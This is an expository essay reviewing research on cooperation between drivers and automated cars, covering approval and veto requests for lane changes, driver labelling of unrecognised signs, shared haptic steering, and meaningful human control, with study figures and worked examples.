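In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, an early paper on cooperation between driver and car, Walch, Sieber and colleagues warned that drivers might find it annoying to take full control whenever the car reached a limit. They proposed involving drivers in the car's decisions instead. Researchers have since tried having the car ask the driver questions while it keeps driving, and having the driver and car turn the steering wheel together.

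### Suggest, approve or veto

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, a report in the JARI Research Journal, call such a question a request to engage. Unlike a takeover request, it comes when nothing dangerous is happening, and the driver doesn't have to take the wheel. It can suggest an action to the driver, offer to carry one out if the driver approves, or announce one that the driver has a limited time to veto. (Inagaki and Sheridan's veto let drivers refuse to take over. This one lets them refuse a manoeuvre.)

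Suppose a commuter's car is driving itself at 60 km/h on a motorway and comes up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h, while the passing lane flows freely. In each version, the car slows and displays a traffic notice for four seconds, then makes its request, which lasts six seconds.

| Form | Request | If the driver responds | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Advises the driver to take over and overtake | Driver overtakes by hand | Car stays in the queue |
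| Approve | Offers to overtake | Driver presses a button; car overtakes | Car stays in the queue |
| Veto | Announces that it will overtake in six seconds | Driver presses a button; car stays in the queue | Car overtakes |

The car is safe in the queue, so staying there only makes the trip longer. A kilometre takes three minutes at 20 km/h and one minute at 60. If the commuter is asleep and doesn't respond, a car that needs approval stays in the queue, while a car that allows only a veto pulls out into faster traffic.

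Muslim and colleagues tested this scene with 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a moving simulator. Each driver tried all three versions and a car that followed the queue without making any request.

| | No request | Suggest | Approve | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver overtook by hand | 34 | 37 | 2 | 9 |
| Car overtook | – | – | 36 | 25 |
| Stayed behind the queue | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Average gap to a car in the passing lane | 1.12 s | 0.83 s | 0.47 s | 0.55 s |

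Drivers hardly needed the suggestion to overtake, since 34 of the 40 drivers overtook without one. An offer to do the overtaking had a much larger effect. Nearly everyone accepted it, and the car drove itself for over a minute longer on average than with no request.

Fifteen drivers used the veto to cancel the overtaking manoeuvre, but nine of them then overtook by hand, so most of those who refused had no objection to overtaking itself. Drivers complained that six seconds was very little time to decide while faster cars were passing. Someone who was reading would have even less time, since the slowest driver in Lu and colleagues' experiment took nearly four seconds just to look up after a monitoring request.

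Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted the approval version more than the veto version, but the drivers' ratings support this only weakly because the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers did trust the veto version significantly less than the version that only made suggestions. They also said they would rather use either of the versions that could not overtake by themselves.

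The drivers' mirror checks are a better reason to be cautious about both buttons. Everyone who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds, but eleven drivers pressed the approval button without checking it, and six let the veto version pull out without checking. The automatic lane changes also left smaller gaps, all far below the three seconds that Muslim and colleagues cite as the recommended minimum. Nobody crashed, but traffic in the passing lane was light.

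Four participants fell asleep while the car was driving, although each drive lasted only about ten minutes. This is a strong reason not to treat a driver's silence as consent.

### Seeing past the car in front

Unlike the car in the motorway scene, the simulated car in *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) needed information from the driver. It had a target speed of 100 km/h on a two-lane rural road and came up behind a car doing 70. The slower car blocked its sensors, so it could not detect oncoming traffic. It asked the driver, "Would you like to overtake?"

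If the driver approved, the car pulled out by itself. Its view improved as it moved across. If it then detected an oncoming vehicle, it returned to its lane and announced the reason. In one version, the driver clicked a button to approve the manoeuvre and clicked again to cancel it. In the other, the driver had to hold the button down for the two or three seconds of the lane change and could let go to cancel. Walch and colleagues designed this for Levels 4 and 5, but a Level 3 car stuck behind a lorry could ask the same question.

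The 32 drivers, aged 24 on average, did a memory task on the touchscreen until the question replaced it. The road was clear in the first 12 trials, and they typically approved after about two and a half seconds. Then, without warning the drivers, the researchers added an oncoming car 246 metres away.

| With an oncoming car | Click (16 drivers) | Hold (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Waited until it had passed | 4 | 4 |
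| Approved too early, then cancelled without the car's help | 1 | 3 |
| Car had to step in at least once | 11 | 9 |

Twenty-four of the 32 drivers approved an overtake into oncoming traffic. The two cars were approaching each other at about 170 km/h, so waiting for the oncoming car to pass would have taken little more than five seconds. The automated car had to intervene twice for seven drivers. When it intervened, the oncoming car was 75 metres away on average and half a metre away in the worst case.

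Holding the button made it easier to change one's mind. Drivers who cancelled by letting go did so a median of 0.12 seconds after approving, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to click again, so the oncoming car was further away (164 metres compared with 92). There were only eight such cancellations, but one driver's account helps explain the difference. The driver was startled, let go by reflex, and thought a second click would have come to mind "far too late".

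The experiment was designed to make mistakes likely. The car followed only 18 metres behind the slower one, which gave the driver a poor view, and after 12 clear roads in a row, drivers expected another. They also knew the car would turn back if necessary, so some may have pressed the button to see what would happen. One admitted approving the manoeuvre and then cancelling it to look at the oncoming lane. The three-quarters figure therefore does not predict the error rate on real roads, although owners of such a car would probably learn the same habits.

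Walch and colleagues recommend that the car keep further back, move towards the centre of the road and ask earlier. *Should I stay or Should I go?* describes Sneak Peek, a related feature that lets the driver shift the car sideways to look past the vehicle in front before accepting an overtake. The researchers studied how 27 drivers used it in a simulator. It seems a sensible addition, since drivers need to see the road ahead to answer the car's question.

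### Naming what the car cannot recognise

A driver can also help the car interpret something its cameras have already detected. In *CooperationCaptcha*, Walch, Colley and Weber asked drivers to label objects the car could not recognise, such as a partly hidden traffic sign. *ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea and compared asking the driver what the object was with asking what the car should do about it.

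Their design gives the driver about ten seconds to answer. The car is travelling at 50 km/h when it detects the unknown object 100 metres ahead. If no answer comes, it holds its speed for 4.4 seconds, then brakes gently at 2.5 m/s² for another 5.6 seconds and stops beside the object. If the driver answers, the car checks that the answer is plausible before following it. For example, it would reject a claimed speed limit of 100 km/h in a town.

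Twenty drivers, aged 21 to 29, each met the same eight signs under both versions, in a simulated German town without other traffic.

| | Name the object | Choose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Time to answer | 5.9 s | 6.4 s |
| Mental workload (20-point scale) | 7.3 | 10.4 |

Naming the sign was easier and more accurate, and drivers trusted that version more. The difference in response time could be due to chance. Both averages are longer than 4.4 seconds, so the car would often have started braking before the driver answered. On Colley and colleagues' schedule, it would have slowed from 50 to about 37 km/h by the time the average driver had named the sign. One participant felt pressured by this. The braking might also annoy a driver following behind, or even put them in danger.

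The question the car asks also affects responsibility. A driver who correctly names a sign warning of children gives the car a fact and leaves it to decide how fast to go, but a driver who tells the car to ignore the sign makes that decision. One participant would have told the car to ignore it because no children were visible, which is defensible if the driver has looked along the pavement and reckless if not. Colley and colleagues note that choosing an action gives the driver more control but requires more awareness of the situation. A driver who has just looked up from a book is better placed to name the sign than to choose what the car should do.

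### When asking is worthwhile

Every question interrupts the driver, and some answers will be wrong. If the alternative is to stop, a simple rule is to ask only when

*p·S* > *I* + *q·W*

Here *p* is the chance that asking avoids a needless stop, *S* is the harm from that stop, *I* is the harm from the interruption, *q* is the chance of a wrong answer, and *W* is the harm from acting on it.

For the object that may be an empty bag, we can use invented numbers and measure every outcome in minutes of delay. Asking has a 50% chance of avoiding a needless four-minute stop. The interruption counts as a quarter of a minute. There is a 2% chance of a wrong answer, which would cause a 60-minute delay because the car would hit something solid and damage its bumper. The left side, the expected delay avoided, is 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes. The right side, the expected delay from asking, is 0.25 + 0.02 × 60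 = 1.45 minutes, so the car should ask.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. With these values, asking stops being worthwhile once more than 2.9% of answers are wrong. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, about 9% of answers were unacceptable even when drivers only had to name a sign. At 9% the right side is 5.65, and the car should stop. If the car could catch nine in ten wrong answers before they did damage, the right side would fall to 0.79, and asking would be worthwhile again. Walch's overtaking car received so many wrong approvals that it could ask drivers only because it had a safeguard of this kind, the ability to turn back.

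The sum also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The driver saves four minutes, but a wrong answer may harm a pedestrian. If the object could be a person lying in the road, *W* becomes so large that no realistic error rate would justify asking the driver. A carmaker should therefore not convert an injury to someone outside the car into minutes that enough convenience could outweigh.

British law requires a self-driving car to be safe with nobody monitoring it. So the driver's answer to a request for help may get the car past an obstacle sooner, but it can't be the only thing preventing a crash.

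### Approving without looking

With all these designs, a distracted driver might press the button just to get rid of the question, and there is a good deal of evidence for this concern. Drivers missed mirror checks in Muslim's experiment, and in Walch's, only six of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror when there was oncoming traffic. One driver in that experiment conceded that "one clicks too thoughtless". Colley and colleagues report that 25 of 28 participants in the earlier labelling experiment said they had looked only at the screen. That was probably why they labelled traffic lights poorly, since a still picture doesn't show the surroundings.

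The drivers in Muslim's study checked the mirror every time they changed lanes by hand, but some of them stopped checking when the car offered to change lanes for them, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the missed checks. They may have assumed that a car able to overtake had already checked the lane beside it, which is reasonable if nobody has told them otherwise. The drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track had made a similar assumption about braking.

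The question should make clear what information the car lacks, as in "I can't see past this car. Is the oncoming lane clear?" If the car instead asks "Would you like to overtake?", it is asking only what the driver wants, and a driver who is tired of following a slow car will naturally say yes. Walch's drivers had heard about the blocked sensors beforehand, but after a dozen easy approvals they may no longer have been thinking about them.

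A car can also check whether the driver has looked at the traffic. Walch and colleagues suggest rejecting an approval when eye tracking shows that the driver has not. BMW's Level 2 system let a glance in the exterior mirror serve as the approval. Checking the driver's gaze would not stop every mistake, because drivers can look without understanding, but it does prevent someone from approving an overtake while looking at a game.

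A record that the driver pressed the button to approve should not settle who is to blame. If the car's request was vague, the driver had six seconds to answer, and the car accepted the answer even though the driver hadn't looked up, the approval is poor evidence that the driver made a decision. The log should include the exact wording of the request, as it should for a takeover request.

### Sharing the steering wheel

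In haptic shared control, the driver and the car steer at the same time, and each senses the other's force through the wheel. An electric motor turns the wheel towards the car's planned path, which helps a driver who wants the same path, while a driver who wants a different one feels the pull and can push back. If the driver applies 3 newton metres to the left and the motor applies 1 to the right, the driver feels the resistance and the wheel turns left with the remaining 2.

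Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of more than 200 publications, give a general formula for combining the two:

*u* = *λh* + (1 − *λ*)*c*

where *h* is the driver's input, *c* the car's, and *λ* the driver's share. If the driver calls for 10 degrees of steering, the car for none, and *λ* is 0.7, the result is 7 degrees. An all-or-nothing handover allows only two values, 0 while the car drives and 1 once the driver has taken over. Shared control allows everything in between, and *λ* can change gradually.

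Wang and colleagues present shared steering as a way to avoid the abrupt handover at Level 3. They cite experiments in which continuous feedback through the wheel worked better than switching between supervision and manual driving, and others in which it reduced workload or distraction. But drivers can feel this feedback only while holding the wheel, so it doesn't help a Level 3 driver who is reading a newspaper. If the driver must keep correcting the car, they are doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

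At Level 3, shared steering fits most naturally just after a takeover, when drivers in Merat's study needed up to 40 seconds to steer with full stability. The car could increase the driver's share of the steering over that period instead of handing it all over at once. UN Regulation 157 already allows this to a limited extent.

### Shared steering against all-or-nothing handover

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) compared haptic shared control with "traded control". Under traded control, the car stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. It began to take the steering back once the driver had applied less than that for one second.

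Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, most of them students or academics, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. After practice, each drove one manual trial and eight automated ones, four with each kind of control, in random order. Each trial lasted about 100 seconds. The driver had no pedals, and the car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles.

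In every automated trial, the car failed without alerting the driver and steered towards a motorcyclist. George and colleagues had warned the drivers that the car might misjudge objects and that they had to step in. Stepping in this way is a Level 2 duty, and neither version issued a takeover request.

| Measure | Shared compared with traded control | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations | < 0.001 |
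| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower by 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of interventions | Higher by 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | No significant difference | 0.36 |

Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, pushed less hard and kept slightly further from a collision. Supporters of shared control would expect this, because the drivers are already helping to steer. The largest differences are the hardest to interpret, because the researchers had to define a reaction and an intervention differently for the two versions. In shared control they looked for the moment when driver and car began to push against each other, and in traded control for the moment when the car gave up control. Time to collision does not depend on these definitions, and shared control had only a modest advantage on that measure.

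After each trial, drivers rated their agreement with statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10. Their responsibility ratings were high with both kinds of control and did not differ significantly. They reported more control, understanding, safety and trust with the shared wheel, although George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

Comments written after the drives help explain why the overall ratings were similar. One driver felt less responsible in traded control when not touching the wheel, and another felt less responsible in shared control when the motor seemed to force a move. Some drivers felt more responsible because they did not trust the car.

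Drivers' sense of control was a poor measure of their actual control. Those who reacted later to the failure tended to rate their control higher, perhaps because a late, large correction feels more like their own action than an early, small one. Drivers also felt that the car "understood" them when it pushed against them less, although it followed a fixed path and did not adapt to them. A manufacturer could raise these ratings by tuning the motor, without making the car more responsive to its driver.

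### Meaningful human control

A better test would consider the system as well as people's feelings about it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to steer, so a fully automated car could meet both if it followed traffic law, respected its passenger's wishes and had a knowledgeable engineer who accepted responsibility for it.

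The theory is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, where something goes wrong and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who should answer for it. It leaves open whose reasons count most. For example, a driver in a hurry may want to overtake, while a lawmaker wants the car to keep a safe gap. A car that obeyed its driver's every wish would track the wrong reasons.

To assess tracing, Santoni de Sio and colleagues use a table in which each person receives a score on a six-point scale for control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of moral responsibility. For each aspect, the highest score among all the people counts. The final result is the lowest of these four figures. Suppose the scores, from 1 to 6, are as follows:

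| | Control | Involvement | Understanding | Awareness of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Highest | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The final score of 5 looks good, but the driver feels responsible for a system they barely understand, and the engineer understands it but doesn't feel responsible. The theory requires at least one person to have both qualities, and this calculation can produce a good score when nobody does. Taking each person's lowest score first would reveal the problem, because the driver would get a 2 and the engineer a 1.

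Requests to engage do fairly well on tracking if the driver has to approve them. The driver's answer shows whether they want to overtake now, which no sensor can measure. A veto tracks the driver's reasons only if the driver is awake, has noticed the request and can decide in six seconds. Both approval and veto have the tracing weakness shown in the table. The driver knows that pressing the button starts a manoeuvre but may not know which parts of the road the car has checked.

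With a shared steering wheel, the driver can feel how the car is steering and correct it continuously, which helps with both conditions. But George's car was steering towards a motorcyclist, which no relevant person had any reason to want, so it did not meet the tracking condition until the driver corrected it. After a crash, it may also be hard to tell whose steering produced the car's path, unless the car recorded the driver's force and the motor's separately. An all-or-nothing handover leaves a clearer record of who was steering, but the driver is less prepared.

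Neither design teaches the driver how the system works. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe research that found a critical mismatch around Level 3 between the skills drivers have and the skills they need. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told them that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure buyers understand their cars' assistance functions.

### What drivers feel responsible for

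Two studies of real users give some evidence of how such control feels, though neither tested a car sold as Level 3. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system, for moments when drivers described a manoeuvre together with a feeling of safety or trust. They also judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

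In all 37 cases where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted, but 13 of the 54 manoeuvres that felt safe also went against the driver's wishes. Some drivers felt safe because they could easily take over, others because they believed the car drove better than they did. Feeling unsafe is therefore a useful sign that the car is failing to track its driver's reasons, but feeling safe is only weak evidence that the car is tracking them. The link results partly from the study's method, because Suryana and colleagues judged both the feeling and the car's behaviour from the same remarks. They also recruited through social media, which probably attracted enthusiasts.

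The experience of one of those users supports having the car ask. This driver had stopped trusting the car because it often chose the wrong lane. After an update, the car proposed lane changes and waited for confirmation. The driver began to trust it again and called the next journey "the smoothest trip I've ever taken".

In *Who's in charge?*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, Erhardsson and Lidander (2020) compared drivers' legal responsibility with how responsible the drivers felt. They reanalysed interviews with 19 people who had tried two systems in California in 2019, one at Level 2 and one that simulated Level 4 in traffic jams. The second system asked the driver to take over, with a minute's notice, when the jam cleared, so using it must have felt much like using a Level 3 system.

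| Who felt responsible for driving | Level 2 | Simulated Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 13 | 10 |
| The driver, to some extent | 2 | 3 |
| The system | 2 | 5 |

Only two of the 19 people matched the legal position with both systems, though not everyone gave a clear answer. With Level 2, two people made the more dangerous mistake of thinking the system was responsible when they themselves were. With simulated Level 4, the more common mistake was to feel responsible for driving that the system was doing. People explained that they had switched it on, could switch it off, or were simply the driver.

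Erhardsson and Lidander cite a principle from Flemisch and others that people should not bear more responsibility than their authority and ability allow. People's sense of responsibility doesn't reliably follow this principle. George's participants felt responsible after a short briefing, even though the car did not warn them of its failures. Telling people they are responsible may be enough to make them feel so, whether or not they have a fair chance to prevent a crash.

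Erhardsson and Lidander also tested symbols meant to show who was responsible, and concluded that a symbol alone was not enough. A car would have to explain both what the driver may stop doing and what they must still do. Otherwise, someone who was lawfully reading when the car hit a lorry might tell the police they were at fault because they had pressed the button.
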